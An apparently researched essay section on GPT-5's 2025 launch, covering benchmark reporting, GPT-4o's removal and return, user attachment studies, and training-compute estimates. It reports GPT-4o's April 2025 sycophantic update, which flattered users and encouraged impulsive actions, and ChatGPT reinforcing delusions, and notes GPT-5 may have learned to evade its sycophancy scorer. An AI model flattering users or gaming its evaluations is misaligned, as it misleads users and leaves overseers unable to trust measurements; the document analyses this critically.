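SWE-bench Verified is closer to everyday work. The model receives the code of a real software project and a description of a problem, and has to write a fix that passes the project's tests. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, human reviewers checked all 500 tasks and estimated that 196 would take under 15 minutes to fix and only 45 would take more than an hour. OpenAI presented GPT-5's score of 74.9% as a new high, 5.8 points above o3's. A model that scores well on such repairs may not be as good at building a whole application from one request,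 and VentureBeat reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 seemed better than GPT-5 at some tasks of that kind. OpenAI stopped using the benchmark in February 2026.

The claim about factual errors may have mattered more to ordinary users. OpenAI wrote that, with web search on, GPT-5's answers were about 45% less likely than GPT-4o's to contain a factual error, and with thinking about 80% less likely than o3's. The system card gives more exact figures of 44% and 78%, and specifies that they count answers with at least one major error. OpenAI's automated grader, which had web access, also counted these errors. When people independently checked a set of the claims, they agreed with the grader 75% of the time. OpenAI reviewed the disagreements by hand and found that the grader tended to catch more errors than the people had, which is some reassurance, though OpenAI was checking its own grader.

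The gains were much smaller on SimpleQA's short factual questions, when the models had to answer from memory:

| Model, without web search | Correct answers | False answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, thinking model | 55% | 40% |
| o3 | 54% | 46% |
| GPT-5, fast model | 46% | 47% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 52% |

In February, GPT-4.5 had given slightly fewer false answers than GPT-5's thinking model did in August. GPT-5 does not seem to have known many more facts than its predecessors. Web search cannot fully explain its better results elsewhere, because even without search the thinking model made over five times fewer errors than o3 on long, open-ended questions. Perhaps it had learned to leave out claims it was unsure of, which is easier in a long answer than in a short one. Users would have noticed little improvement when they asked for an obscure date with search turned off, but they might have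 noticed a lot when they asked for a researched overview.

### The 23 missing tasks

OpenAI disclosed in a footnote to its launch post that it had run SWE-bench Verified on a fixed set of 477 tasks instead of all 500. PC Gamer reported that this note came with the corrected charts, and that some observers, including Elon Musk, asked about the missing 23 tasks. They suspected OpenAI had dropped inconvenient tasks to narrowly beat Claude Opus 4.1, which Anthropic had released two days before GPT-5 with a score of 74.5%.

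GPT-5's score of 74.9% on 477 tasks means it solved about 357. Counting the 23 omitted tasks as failures would lower its score to about 71.5%, three points below Opus 4.1's 74.5%. Counting them all as solved would raise it to about 76%. Opus 4.1 solved about 372 tasks, assuming Anthropic ran all 500, so GPT-5 would have needed to solve about 15 of the omitted 23 to match it, a lower rate than it achieved on the rest.

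OpenAI probably did not pick the tasks to suit GPT-5. It had also left out 23 tasks when it released GPT-4.1 in April 2025, because their solutions could not run on its computers. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes such omissions as fairly common among developers. Epoch AI excludes 16 tasks from its own tests, typically because they need network access or depend on incompatible software. Anthropic left out 11 for Claude Sonnet 3.7 but used all 500 for later releases. Because OpenAI ran o3 and GPT-4o on the same 477 tasks as GPT-5, the comparison among its own models is fair.

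The omission is therefore defensible, but the way OpenAI reported it in August is less so. In April, OpenAI had said that GPT-4.1's score would fall from 54.6% to 52.1% if the missing tasks counted as failures. For GPT-5 it gave only the number of tasks, even though counting the missing ones as failures would have moved its score from above a competitor's to below it. That week's contest is best described as a tie, because a lead of 0.4 points is two tasks out of 500, and a model can gain or lose that many between runs.

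### Ability and trust

The faulty charts probably misled few people about GPT-5's abilities for long. The correct coding percentages were on the screen the whole time, a presenter later read out the scores of 74.9% for GPT-5 and 69.1% for o3, and OpenAI replaced the coding chart within hours. The 23 missing tasks and the SimpleQA results were better reasons to doubt the model than either chart, and the long-answer results were a better reason for enthusiasm.

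The damage to trust was greater, because outsiders had little besides OpenAI's word for most of these figures on launch day. If a company publishes a chart in which 69.1 is as tall as 30.8, people will wonder how carefully it checked the numbers that they can't see. Martin thought the chart revealed so much about the company's culture that he was surprised the press moved on to the product by the second day. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and a long-standing critic of language models, listed "vibe-coded graphs" among his complaints about the industry in *GPT-5: Overdue, overhyped and underwhelming*. (Vibe coding means letting a model write a program without checking the code closely.)

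It is unclear how much the charts contributed to the bad reception. Marcus reports that on Polymarket, a betting site, the odds that OpenAI would have the best AI model at the end of August fell from 75% to 14% within an hour on launch night. But bettors had also seen the benchmark scores, the demonstrations and the first users' reactions, so the effect of the charts can't be separated from the rest. Altman told reporters later that month that OpenAI had "totally screwed up" parts of the launch, but he meant the withdrawal of GPT-4o and the new model's colder tone, according to Roytburg (2025), in *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*.

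A year later, OpenAI again corrected launch figures, changing several benchmark results in its GPT-6 Astra announcement within about a day of publishing it on 3 September 2026 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*).

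## The removal and return of GPT-4o

Altman apologised most plainly for the mistake of withdrawing an older model, GPT-4o. It had been ChatGPT's default for 451 days when GPT-5 replaced it, longer than any model since the original, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). GPT-4o was well behind GPT-5 on OpenAI's benchmarks, but many people had got used to it, and some had become very fond of it.

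### The first week

On 7 August OpenAI removed GPT-4o and the other older models from an account as soon as GPT-5 reached it. Only Enterprise and education customers, who were due to get GPT-5 a week later, had any time to prepare. Willison (2025) pointed out that there was no deprecation period, in which a company keeps a product running after warning that it will be removed. Existing chats begun with GPT-4o or GPT-4.5 reopened in GPT-5, and those begun with o3 reopened in GPT-5 Thinking. Wu adds that during the launch demonstration OpenAI had asked GPT-4o to write its own eulogy.

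Reddit's ChatGPT forum filled with complaints almost at once. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a post with 10,000 upvotes that called the change "the biggest bait-and-switch in AI history".

On 8 August Altman and several colleagues took questions about the launch on Reddit. Ticong's *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (2025) reported that complaints about GPT-4o quickly took over the thread. One participant wrote that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend", a line quoted in TechRadar's *'We hear you'* and repeated in newspapers. Around noon in California, about a day after OpenAI removed GPT-4o, Altman replied, "ok, we hear you all on 4o", and promised to bring the model back for Plus subscribers. He said OpenAI would watch how many people used it before deciding how long to keep it.

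GPT-4o returned over the weekend, though Plus subscribers first had to switch on a setting for legacy models, according to Thurrott's *ChatGPT’s Model Picker Brings Back 4o Model Alongside New GPT-5 Controls*. On 12 August OpenAI put it back in the model picker for all paying users, but free users did not get it back. "If we ever do deprecate it, we will give plenty of notice," Altman wrote.

Altman had also promised a warmer GPT-5, and on 15 August OpenAI updated the model to make its default tone friendlier. He made his "totally screwed up" admission at a dinner with reporters that same week. According to Roytburg, Altman drew a lesson about changing a product for hundreds of millions of people in a single day.

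### Three complaints

Some of the people who wanted GPT-4o back had lost a working method. People learn by trial which wording produces which result from a language model, and what they learn about one model may not carry over to the next. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) quotes a post by one person who ran a creative business and called losing GPT-4o without notice "a huge blow". Software companies usually announce a removal early and name a replacement. Within days of the removal, Altman wrote on X that it had been a mistake to suddenly withdraw models that people depended on in their work. OpenAI later acknowledged that some subscribers had needed more time to move tasks such as coming up with creative ideas.

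Others could do the same things with GPT-5 but disliked its manner. They found it cold and clipped, and some compared it to an "overworked secretary". OpenAI had made the change on purpose. Its launch post described GPT-5 as "less effusively agreeable" than GPT-4o, with fewer unnecessary emojis, and said that talking to it should feel like chatting with a helpful friend with PhD-level intelligence. OpenAI also offered four optional personalities, called Cynic, Robot, Listener and Nerd. Many users evidently did not experience GPT-5 as a friend. "I don't care if your new model is smarter," one wrote in a post that Lai quotes. That user could have accepted every benchmark score in the launch presentation, so the complaint is evidence about GPT-5 as a product but very little evidence about how fast AI was improving.

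The third group had lost something they treated as a companion. One person wrote on Reddit, "I literally lost my only friend overnight with no warning." Others had named their chatbot and believed its character depended on the specific model. One user in Lai's collection wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Making GPT-5 better or friendlier did not help these people, because they did not want a replacement.

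The complaints overlapped, of course. A novelist who had worked with GPT-4o every evening for a year might have had all three.

### How far the protesters spoke for everyone

Two studies counted the complaints in X posts with the hashtag #keep4o. Lai used English-language posts from 6 to 14 August 2025, which came to 1,482 after removing duplicates. Two researchers read every post and independently marked which of ten themes it contained, and they agreed closely. Wu, an independent researcher, collected 61,846 original posts in 38 languages from August 2025 to the end of March 2026. That was too many to read by hand, so Wu wrote categories and had GPT-4o mini sort the posts into them. About 40% of the posts with enough text to interpret gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, and each could be counted under up to two reasons.

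| Complaint | Lai: share of all 1,482 posts | Wu: share of the 22,879 posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|---|
| Broken workflows | 13% | 11% (support with work, study and daily tasks, and shared history) |
| Colder tone or worse replies | No separate figure | 31% |
| Loss of a companion | 27% | 37% (trust, emotional support, continuity) |

The columns have different denominators and the categories match only roughly. Still, attachment came up much more often than workflows in both studies, about twice as often in Lai's and three times as often in Wu's. Neither study attributes the protest to loneliness alone. In Wu's collection, 29% of the posts that gave a reason appealed to users' rights, and 28% said no other model was an adequate substitute. More than half of Lai's posts fitted none of the ten themes.

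The studies describe people who had already taken a side by posting under #keep4o, so they don't show how many users missed GPT-4o. The posts Lai studied came from only 381 accounts, and those Wu studied came from 6,270, with an average of almost ten posts each. Lai warns that people posting for an audience may heighten their grief. The hashtag probably also over-represents attachment, because someone whose spreadsheet routine broke would complain once or switch to a competitor, while someone who felt they had lost a friend had reason to keep posting for months.

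The best-known usage figure is OpenAI's January 2026 report that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI did not say whom it had counted. Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026) mentions that only paying subscribers could choose the model at that time. If the total included free users, most of the people counted could not have chosen GPT-4o. For example, if one user in twenty paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could choose it.

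The absolute number may also have been large, since 0.1% of the previous summer's 700 million weekly users would be 700,000 people, more than a hundred times the number of accounts in Wu's collection. The 0.1% figure also dates from almost six months after the launch, when many who had preferred GPT-4o in August would have moved on. So it seems that the vocal users were a small minority of ChatGPT users, that many more people silently agreed with them, and that nobody outside OpenAI can estimate the size of either group well.

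Altman gave a different estimate at the August dinner, saying that "way under" 1% of users had an unhealthy relationship with ChatGPT. A tenth of 1% would again have been 700,000 people. He did not explain how OpenAI decided which relationships were unhealthy.

### The flattering update of April 2025

OpenAI had its own reasons for not wanting ChatGPT to sound like GPT-4o. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o that made it noticeably sycophantic. The updated model praised users too much, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours.

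OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company's reinforcement learning combines several reward signals, which cover correctness, safety, helpfulness and whether users like the answer. The weight of each signal shapes the resulting model. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and people tend to give a thumbs-up to replies that agree with them. OpenAI believed that this signal, together with changes to the model's memory and data, had weakened the main reward signal that had kept flattery in check. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

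OpenAI's checks before release did not catch the update's sycophancy. The automated tests looked good, but none of them measured sycophancy, and a small group of ordinary users seemed to like the update. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly "off", but none of them named sycophancy as the problem, and several worried more about its tone and style. OpenAI trusted the users' reaction over the experts' unease and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The episode gave the company good reason to doubt that a popular model personality was good for people, and it faced the same doubt in August, when users protested the removal of GPT-4o.

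### How OpenAI tested GPT-5 for flattery

OpenAI trained GPT-5 to be less sycophantic. It scored the model's replies for sycophancy in conversations like those in ChatGPT and used the scores as a reward signal. It also trained the model on examples that would normally lead it to agree too readily. According to OpenAI's launch post, these steps cut sycophantic replies from 14.5% to less than 6%.

Those percentages come from what OpenAI calls an offline evaluation, in which the model answers a fixed set of messages that the company chose because they could elicit flattery. They therefore don't mean that one in seven of GPT-4o's everyday answers was flattery. GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's fast model 0.052 and its thinking model 0.040. The GPT-4o tested was the latest version, from well after the April rollback, so the model that people wanted back was still nearly three times as prone to flattery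 on this test as the fast model, its direct successor.

The system card also includes results from early trials in which OpenAI gave some users the new fast model and checked a random sample of replies. Sycophancy was 69% less common than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among subscribers, roughly in line with the 64% drop implied by the offline scores. OpenAI called the online results preliminary and published only the relative change. A 70% drop could be from 10% of replies to 3%, or from 1% to 0.3%, and the first would matter far more.

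The model's good sycophancy score also calls for caution because OpenAI had trained it to score well. If the same kind of scoring produced both the reward and the test result, the model may have learned in part to avoid the forms of flattery that the scorer recognises. The fall in sycophancy in real traffic still makes a large improvement likely, though OpenAI measured that itself too.

### Why honesty can feel like coldness

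A sycophantic reply agrees with the user against the evidence, while a warm one is kind in manner whether or not it agrees. If a woman asks ChatGPT about her plan to spend her savings on a café, and her budget leaves out the rent, a reply that calls the plan inspired is warm and sycophantic. A reply that admires the work she has put in and then points out the missing rent is warm and honest. One that says only that the budget omits the rent is honest but rather cold.

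If she has been getting replies of the first kind and now gets the third, she will notice the change in tone, which is visible in every line. She asked because she didn't know about the rent, so she can't recognise the earlier flattery. Users therefore notice the drawback of a less sycophantic model but not most of its benefit. OpenAI acknowledged in the launch post that reducing sycophancy can make users less satisfied.

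Flattery can be removed without losing warmth, but this is hard to do precisely. Both kinds of reply contain praise and enthusiasm, so a scorer that penalizes flattering replies is likely to penalize some friendly, honest ones too. OpenAI had also set out to make the style less effusive, with fewer emojis, so users could not tell which changes were safety improvements and which were matters of taste. OpenAI's expert testers had a similar problem in April, when they noticed the tone but did not recognize the flattery.

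*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical comparison of GPT generations, disputes the protesters' claim that the newer models had lost their empathy. It describes research on attachment that would explain #keep4o as grief over a replacement rather than a rational judgement about lost ability. That explanation fits the people who mourned Rui much better than it fits the owner of the creative business, since a sudden change to her tools could cost her money whether or not she was attached to them.

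### Should OpenAI have brought it back?

A few days after the launch, Platformer argued that people deserve at least several months to move from one model to another, except where a model poses a risk of catastrophic harm, and that AI companies should give them as much control as possible over which model they use. Lai's results give this some support. Among 31 posts that described the change in words such as "forced" or "imposed", about half also made demands about rights or consent, compared with 15% of the posts that said little or nothing about losing a choice. The language of friendship and grief showed no such pattern. The sample of 31 posts is very small, and a correlation between words in the same post is weak evidence about motives. Still, the results suggest that the way OpenAI made the change caused some of the anger, regardless of what people felt about GPT-5.

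The argument against bringing back GPT-4o is that OpenAI rewarded dependence by doing so. If a model becomes popular partly by telling people what they want to hear, their wish to keep it is a product of that fault and a poor guide to whether they should have it. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* cites a researcher who called the attachment itself a safety concern, because a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its withdrawal. In November 2025, an OpenAI employee who posts as roon wrote that GPT-4o was "insufficiently aligned" and that he hoped it would die soon. He later deleted the post.

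Reports from the week of the launch gave some support to this worry. The Wall Street Journal analysed 96,000 ChatGPT conversations that people had posted online since May 2023 and found dozens in which the chatbot made delusional claims to users who seemed to believe them. The New York Times reported on 300 hours of conversation between ChatGPT and a man who became convinced he had discovered a formula that could take down the internet. A psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of the conversation thought the man appeared to be having a manic episode. These cases are serious, but they concern ChatGPT over more than two years, not GPT-4o in particular. The Journal's sample also included only conversations that people chose to post, so it doesn't show how common the problem was.

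Altman wrote that people's attachment to particular models felt "different and stronger" than their attachment to earlier technology, and that OpenAI did not want its AI to reinforce the delusions of users in a fragile state (Axios). At the dinner, he said OpenAI would let people use ChatGPT the way they wanted, but not to the point of accidentally exploiting the most vulnerable.

OpenAI's actions fit neither argument well. It presented the removal as a simplification, not a safety measure, so restoring GPT-4o did not reverse any safety decision. If the company had thought the model dangerous, charging for it would not have protected anyone, since subscribers are no less likely than free users to be lonely or unwell. Those most worried about dependence had the strongest reason to want a gradual withdrawal, because losing a chatbot overnight is worst for someone relying on it through a depression.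 The sudden removal is therefore hard to defend from either side. Whether OpenAI should have kept the model for another six months is less clear, because it depends on how many people the model was harming, which nobody had measured.

### The second withdrawal

OpenAI's later changes addressed the risk without removing the model. By late September the router was also diverting sensitive conversations away from GPT-4o, and Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the switch could happen in the middle of a chat. People who had paid to keep GPT-4o could now lose it during the emotional conversations they had wanted it for, and Wu's data show renewed activity around changes of this kind. In late October OpenAI also added a passage to its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. The passage discourages language that could isolate people or make them emotionally reliant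 on the assistant, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*.

Meanwhile OpenAI tried to make its new models more likeable. It said that feedback about GPT-4o had directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which came with settings for warmth and enthusiasm. On 22 January 2026 it made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational, and less than three weeks later it updated the model again to be more "measured and grounded in tone".

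On 29 January OpenAI announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, together with GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, o4-mini and the original GPT-5. It gave two reasons: the improvements in personality were now in place, and hardly anyone still chose the old model. It did not mention sycophancy or dependence. The 15 days' notice was arguably less than the "plenty of notice" OpenAI had promised. It had announced GPT-5's retirement about three months ahead, and in May 2026 it gave 30 days' notice for GPT-4.5 and 90 for o3. GPT-4o's users had shown more clearly than users of these other models that they needed time.

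The protest was larger than in August. Posting under #keep4o rose quickly after the announcement and peaked around 13 February, at the highest level in Wu's eight months of data. It stayed high for some time, then gradually declined. Only 2% of the interpretable posts over the whole period were mainly about alternatives or ways to switch, so most of the protesters do not seem to have been preparing to leave. This time OpenAI did not reverse its decision. Business, Enterprise and education customers could keep using GPT-4o inside custom GPTs, the tailored versions of ChatGPT they had set up, until 3 April (OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*).

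Developers kept access to GPT-4o through the API, and a determined user could have reached it that way. But on 17 February OpenAI also withdrew the API version that was updated to match the one in ChatGPT, and the newest fixed version it still offered was from November 2024. It seems that after 3 April OpenAI no longer offered, in any form, the GPT-4o that people had talked to in the summer of 2025.

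## Training compute: why GPT-5 was probably a smaller run than GPT-4.5

GPT-5's training run was probably a small fraction of the 10²⁷ or more operations that OpenAI's old naming convention implied. In September 2025 Epoch AI argued that GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which would make it the first GPT model to use less than its predecessor. If that is right, the disappointment in August is weak evidence about what happens when a company trains a much larger model, because GPT-5 was not one.

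### How outsiders estimate a training run

OpenAI has published no training compute figure for GPT-4, GPT-4.5 or GPT-5. Outsiders estimate compute by multiplying either the model's size by the amount of text it was trained on, or the number of chips by their speed and running time.

tmychow did both for GPT-4. According to unconfirmed reports, the model used about 280 billion parameters (its adjustable internal numbers) to process each token, and trained on 13 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so the total is 6 × 280 billion × 13 trillion, or about 2.2 × 10²⁵. Other reports say that OpenAI ran 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips for about three months. An A100 can do 312 trillion operations a second, but large runs reach only part of that speed. At 33% of it, the total is 2.0 × 10²⁵. The two results agree well, though both depend on leaks that could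 share a source.

Epoch AI had better evidence about GPT-4.5's chips than about the model itself. It used satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Goodyear, Arizona, and another outside estimate to put the cluster at 40,000 to 100,000 H100s. It thought the run had lasted 90 to 165 days, probably from May to September 2024. An H100 is about three times as fast as an A100, so at the same 33% utilisation these ranges give between 1 × 10²⁶ and 4.4 × 10²⁶ operations. Karpathy said GPT-4.5 had ten times GPT-4's pre-training compute, which implies about 2 × 10²⁶ operations, within that range.

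GPT-5's training compute is the hardest to estimate, because there is no comparable evidence about its cluster or its size. When developers disclosed too little, Epoch AI used test scores to identify models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, looking for any that scored at least as well as the lowest-scoring model known to exceed that threshold. But by 2025 developers could reach high scores with less training compute, so a high score was no longer good evidence of a large run.

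The estimate for GPT-5 therefore rests mostly on an argument about OpenAI's incentives, though some circumstantial evidence also supports it. According to Epoch AI, most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4, including o3, used less than three times GPT-4's compute. If GPT-5 did too, its run took at most about 6 × 10²⁵ operations. Even the low estimate for GPT-4.5 is five times GPT-4's compute.

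| Model | Estimated training compute (operations) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | About 2 × 10²⁵ | Unconfirmed reports about the model and the chips |
| GPT-4.5 | 1 × 10²⁶ to 4.4 × 10²⁶ | Estimated cluster size and duration |
| GPT-5 | Probably between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 | Indirect argument; no direct evidence about the run |
| GPT-5, had OpenAI kept to the convention | More than 10²⁷ | A hundred times GPT-4 |

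### Trading pre-training for post-training

Companies used to spend little on post-training. Epoch AI illustrates this with hypothetical costs for GPT-4.5 of $200 million for pre-training and $2 million for post-training. At those costs, tripling the pre-training would take another $400 million, while tripling the post-training would take another $4 million. Epoch AI argues that the reasoning methods that appeared around September 2024 made tripling post-training at least as useful as tripling pre-training, so a company with a limited budget would spend on post-training first.

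Epoch AI also estimates that these methods let a company cut pre-training by a factor of about ten and still get the same performance. In the illustration, $20 million of pre-training plus $2 million of the new post-training would match the older $202 million model. The total falls to $22 million, a saving of about nine times. (GPT-4.5 probably cost more than the illustration assumes. Epoch AI expects its cost to have been somewhat below the $500 million or so that xAI spent on Grok 4. A larger bill hardly changes the ratio, since nearly all of it is pre-training.)

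The factor of ten comes from *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, which Epoch AI had published a month earlier. Epoch AI fitted a curve to the benchmark scores of ordinary GPT models against their pre-training compute, then used it to estimate how much compute an ordinary model would have needed to match o1, a reasoning model. On GPQA, a graduate-level science test, the estimate was about nine times GPT-4o's pre-training compute. Other models and benchmarks gave figures from 1 to 100 times, with a central estimate of around 10.

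The researchers called parts of their method "quite suspicious". They had few data points and had to guess which ordinary model each reasoning model was built on. A more basic problem is that reasoning models do better partly because they think for longer when answering questions. In a comparison of two Claude models from Anthropic, about half the gain came from this extra thinking and half from the training itself. The illustration therefore shows a reduction in training compute only. Some of that compute is used later to answer hard questions, which is why OpenAI wanted a router that would not send easy questions to the thinking model.

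The exchange also works better for some abilities than for others. About 10% of the benchmarks that Epoch AI examined showed essentially no improvement from reasoning, and OpenAI reportedly found little gain in personal writing and editing when it compared its first reasoning model with GPT-4o. Mathematics and programming gained much more, probably because a program can check answers automatically, which gives a clear training signal. GPT-5 fits this pattern, since it beat GPT-4.5 at coding but gave slightly more false answers to SimpleQA's short factual questions. Someone who mainly wanted better prose or recall of obscure facts could reasonably have found GPT-5 no better than the larger model it replaced.

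Although GPT-5's final training run was probably smaller than GPT-4.5's, Epoch AI thinks that its total development compute, including experiments, was probably higher. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that OpenAI's spending on research and training compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. The 2024 figure combines $3 billion for training with $1 billion of research costs that OpenAI had spread over several years, which Epoch AI doubled by assuming that "several" meant two. Even if the final run for GPT-5 had cost $100 million, it would have been little more than 1% of the 2025 total.

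### Why OpenAI did not post-train a larger model

The compute saving from reasoning training explains how a smaller model could beat GPT-4.5, but not why OpenAI stopped at a smaller model. OpenAI already had a very large pre-trained model in GPT-4.5. If reasoning training cut the compute needed tenfold, applying it to GPT-4.5 should have produced an even better model.

Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 was probably a smaller run because a larger one would have taken more time and experiments. Each practice attempt in reinforcement learning costs more with a larger model. Developers paid 15 times as much for GPT-4.5's output as for GPT-4o's. If prices roughly followed running costs, practice attempts that cost $1 million on GPT-4o would have cost about $15 million on GPT-4.5. OpenAI would have had to repeat many of its experiments, because settings that work on a small model may not suit a large one.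 It also needed more good practice tasks, which take time to design.

OpenAI could have waited until it had solved these problems, but it was under pressure because Anthropic's models had been beating its own at coding and people had already waited a long time for GPT-5. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer in *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that he believed OpenAI had found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than the smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. He said this was "a big disaster" from the company's point of view. OpenAI has not confirmed his account.

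The cost of serving the model may also have mattered, since ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users. Epoch AI gives this less weight because OpenAI could have trained a large model, used its answers to train a small one (a technique called distillation), and served only the small one.

A full hundredfold run was further out of reach. By You's estimate, OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs, the chips used for AI, at the start of 2025, and a run of 10²⁷ operations would occupy at least 200,000 of them for months. One estimate is that 44% of OpenAI's computing capacity went to answering users, which would leave about 280,000 GPUs. A single run would then have tied up more than two-thirds of the GPUs available for training and experiments. You said this "would be pretty irresponsible".

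### Whether GPT-5 shows that scaling failed

A smaller training run cannot show what a larger one would have achieved, so GPT-5 does not directly support the conclusion some people drew from it, that larger models had stopped getting better. GPT-4.5 is a better test because it used about ten times GPT-4's pre-training compute.

Lockwood called GPT-4.5 "a nail in the coffin for scaling laws", the observed patterns of models improving with more compute. He cites its high running costs and public indifference. About six weeks after the release, OpenAI announced that it would withdraw GPT-4.5 from developers. Lockwood also writes that Altman soon stopped talking about superintelligence being imminent, but this seems inconsistent with Altman's remarks that summer.

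tmychow tried to measure whether GPT-4.5 had fallen short. Meta had released eight text-only Llama 3 models within eight months of 2024, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Because Meta made them so close together, most of the difference between them should come from size. From these models, tmychow estimated how much benchmark scores rise with pre-training compute, then calculated what a tenfold increase over GPT-4 should bring. GPT-4.5 was on the trend or slightly above it. The result is useful but not conclusive, since OpenAI's post-training had also improved in the two years after GPT-4, and some of GPT-4.5's score may have come from there.

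If tmychow is right, GPT-4.5's poor reception had more to do with what people compared it to. The best alternative when GPT-4 launched was GPT-3.5, while GPT-4.5 came after two years of improved versions of GPT-4 and several reasoning models. The launch video showed GPT-4.5 losing to the far cheaper o3-mini.

Still, OpenAI's decision not to build a larger GPT-5 is some evidence about the returns to more compute, which were probably too low to justify another large step in 2025. The company had already tried a bigger model and knew better than anyone how it performed. If ten times the compute had produced an obviously superior product, OpenAI would have had a strong reason to accept the delay and expense.

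But the scaling laws predict low returns. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer, described the returns to pre-training as "log-linear", meaning that each tenfold increase in compute brings roughly the same gain. If the first increase costs $20 million and the next $200 million, the second brings about the same improvement for ten times the money. A company can believe the law holds and still decide against another increase while post-training offers a similar gain for a few million dollars. McGrew thought that further scaling of pre-training would wait until the returns from reasoning fell to the same level.

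Grok 4 is an awkward case for optimists about pre-training. According to Transformer, xAI had pre-trained it on more data than any other model, yet observers did not rate it markedly above GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University, suggested that xAI had tried to "brute force" a result without the better algorithms its rivals had developed. He may be right, but the same argument could excuse any large model that disappoints. Transformer's broader view, that pre-training had only paused, is also less independent of Epoch AI than it looks, because the writer had copy-edited Epoch AI's article and relied on it as a key source.

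Large training runs should return if either of two arguments is correct. The first is that post-training could be cheap only while it was small. Epoch AI cites an estimate that companies could scale it up tenfold every four months. At that rate, the $2 million in its illustration would become $20 million after four months, as much as the pre-training, and $2 billion after a year. Well before then, companies would have to expand their whole training budget to keep improving their models. The second, from tmychow, is that long reasoning is expensive to serve, so at some point a larger model that needs fewer steps becomes the cheaper way to answer.

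### The forecast for GPT-6

Epoch AI forecast in September 2025 that "GPT-6" would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5, because it expected new data centres to remove much of the physical limit on larger runs. By December, the world's largest data centre could do more than 20 runs of GPT-4's size each month (Lee, 2025, *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*). A run 100 times the size of GPT-4's would have taken it just under five months. Epoch AI warned that a shortage of good training data could still prevent a return to larger runs.

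OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The company said it had built the model with its largest-ever training run, on more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman said it was OpenAI's first run on that many GPUs, but that the company was not discussing whether Astra was newly pre-trained or how large it was. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* mentions "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment" but does not give the number of operations used in training, and there seems to be no independent estimate.

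Astra's training compute can be roughly estimated from its hardware. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026) quotes Nvidia's chief executive as saying that the chips were Grace Blackwells. Each is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, so 100,000 of them match 250,000 H100s, compared with at most about 100,000 for GPT-4.5. At the same 33% efficiency, Astra's run would pass the high estimate for GPT-4.5 after about 66 days and 10²⁷ operations after about 150. *GPT 6*, an online tracker, dates Astra's pre-training from about January to July 2026, which would be long enough to pass both, but it gives no basis for those dates.

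Epoch AI's forecast is therefore probably right but unresolved. OpenAI's phrase "largest-ever" may refer to the number of chips, and nobody outside the company knows how long the run lasted or how efficiently it used them. Without this information, it is also impossible to check You's prediction that no new pre-training run would reach 10²⁷ operations before 2027. It is also unclear how OpenAI divided the compute between pre-training and reinforcement learning. A very large run would confirm that training compute is growing again, but pre-training might still be a modest part of that run.

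Training compute is also getting harder to define. Epoch AI asks whether a small model's total should include the compute that went into a larger model, if the larger one wrote some of the small one's training text. GPT-5 might be a small run without that compute and a large one with it.

### Should o3 have been GPT-5?

No model OpenAI released in 2025 was trained with as much compute as the number 5 used to imply. OpenAI could reasonably have given that number to o3, which came out in April.

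OpenAI said that o3 had used ten times the compute of o1. On Codeforces, a site for programming contests, o1-preview, o1 and o3 each improved on the previous model by about one standard deviation (a measure of the spread in human contestants' results), according to Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*. Those were large gains, whereas GPT-5's thinking model beat o3 by 5.8 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified. Altman had originally planned to release o3 only as part of GPT-5. If OpenAI had called o3 "GPT-5", the August release might have passed as a solid update with fewer factual errors and a simpler menu.

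The case for calling o3 GPT-5 is weaker on compute. Epoch AI estimated that post-training OpenAI's early reasoning models took between 1% and 30% as much compute as training their base models. If the amount was very small, it could have grown tenfold and still been small. o3 was therefore no closer than GPT-5 to using a hundred times GPT-4's training compute. It would also have made a poor everyday model, because people would have waited for it to reason about simple requests and might have noticed little improvement in its help with writing. OpenAI might then have faced much the same complaints in April.

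A different name would have changed which models people compared, but not how good either model was. GPT-5 came out 29 months after GPT-4 but less than four months after o3. Many people who called the August release a small step were comparing it with o3, and mistook a few months' improvement for the result of more than two years.

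## Commentators and officials who called AGI fears overblown

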